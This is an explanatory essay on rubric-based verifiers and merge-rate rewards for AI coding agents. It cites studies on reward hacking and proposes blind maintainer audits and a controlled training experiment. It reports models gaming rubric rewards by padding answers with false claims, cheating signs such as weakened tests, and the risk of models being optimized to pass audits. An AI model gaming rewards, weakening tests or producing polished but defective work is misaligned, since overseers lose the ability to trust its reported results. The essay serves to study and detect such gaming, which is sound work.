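A rubric is a checklist for judging a change, and it makes a verifier's reasons easier to inspect. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore each repository and write one. The items covered the scope of the edit, the requirements, signs of cheating such as weakened tests, and expected behaviour. Each had a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3. Another model then marked each item as met ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$), and the change's score was

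$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Using rubric scores to choose the best of 16 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.2% when a model judged the patches directly, 49.0% when an agent wrote tests to choose between them, and 39.6% when the choice was random. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches cost about 29 cents per task, compared with 52 cents for agent-written tests.

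Some of the rubrics' extra strictness was useful. When a patch passed the benchmark's tests but scored low on the rubrics, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed items as worthwhile objections, such as a missed root cause. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken, so using the rubrics as a reward would add a lot of noise. Raghavendra and colleagues haven't tested the rubrics in reinforcement learning.

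Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on rubrics for medical and science questions. A stronger grader greatly reduced reward hacking, but the rubrics were still incomplete. In the medical run with the strong grader, AI judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims.

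A code rubric could fail in the same way if most of its items check for the presence of tests, comments and error handling in a pull request. It also needs items that penalise unnecessary code and false claims, though nobody can list every fault in advance.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit should check whether correctness rises with the merge rate. Every few weeks, the developer could give the old and new models the same tasks and send a random sample of their changes, both merged and rejected, to a panel of maintainers. As in METR's study, the panel should also review some human-written changes and shouldn't know who wrote each change. Unlike METR's maintainers, panel members should have a working test environment and enough time to look for hidden defects.

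*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge who is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount shifts every result equally, so a constant bias can't explain why the training reward rises while the judge's score falls. Even a panel as strict as METR's could therefore detect a decline. This argument fails if the panel also mistakes polish for quality, so its members need to run the code.

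The measure that Mahmoud and colleagues used to track reward hacking could be adapted for pull requests:

$$E = \frac{\text{newly merged changes that the panel finds defective}}{\text{all newly merged changes}}$$

"Newly merged" means that reviewers rejected the old model's change for a task and accepted the new model's. If $E$ rises during training, more of the apparent improvement is false. In the original study's medical run with a weak grader, the equivalent figure rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

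Audits require many reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in defective changes from 20% to 30%, the panel would need to review about 290 changes from each model, roughly as many AI patches as in METR's whole study. Detecting a rise to 25% would take almost 1,100 from each. Developers shouldn't train on the audit results or repeatedly use them to choose between versions, because models would then be optimized to pass the audit.

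### An experiment on the central worry

To find out whether rewarding merges favours appearance over correctness, researchers could train identical copies of one model on three different rewards. They would first collect about 20,000 attempts at real issues and label each attempt in three ways:

- **Merge:** a maintainer decides whether to merge the change after ten minutes of ordinary review.
- **Tests:** the project's existing tests pass or fail.
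- **Audited correctness:** engineers decide whether the change works, using much more thorough tests and their own investigation.

The researchers would train one reward model on each set of labels and use each reward model to train a separate copy of the coding model, with the same tasks, algorithm and amount of computing. A fourth copy would get random rewards, to show how much the model changes without a useful signal. Maintainers would work in private copies of the repositories, as they did for METR, so volunteers wouldn't have to deal with thousands of experimental pull requests.

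All four models would then attempt new issues. Ordinary reviewers would decide which changes to merge, and a separate blind panel would check which of the changes worked. If the worry is justified, training on merges will raise the merge rate much more than the share of correct changes, and reviewers will accept a larger share of defective changes. If training on merges raises the share of correct changes about as much as training on the audited labels does, merges are a better reward than the worked example suggests.

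The researchers should also repeat the merge condition with reviewers who have an hour and can run the code. The harm should shrink as reviewers catch more defects. If it doesn't, something other than missed defects is probably responsible.

The ten-minute reviews would take about 3,300 hours. The audited labels would take around 20,000 hours at an hour each. Building 500 tasks would take about the same time, at the 40 hours FrontierCode spent on each. The tasks might be the better use of that time, because their tests could grade any number of later attempts.
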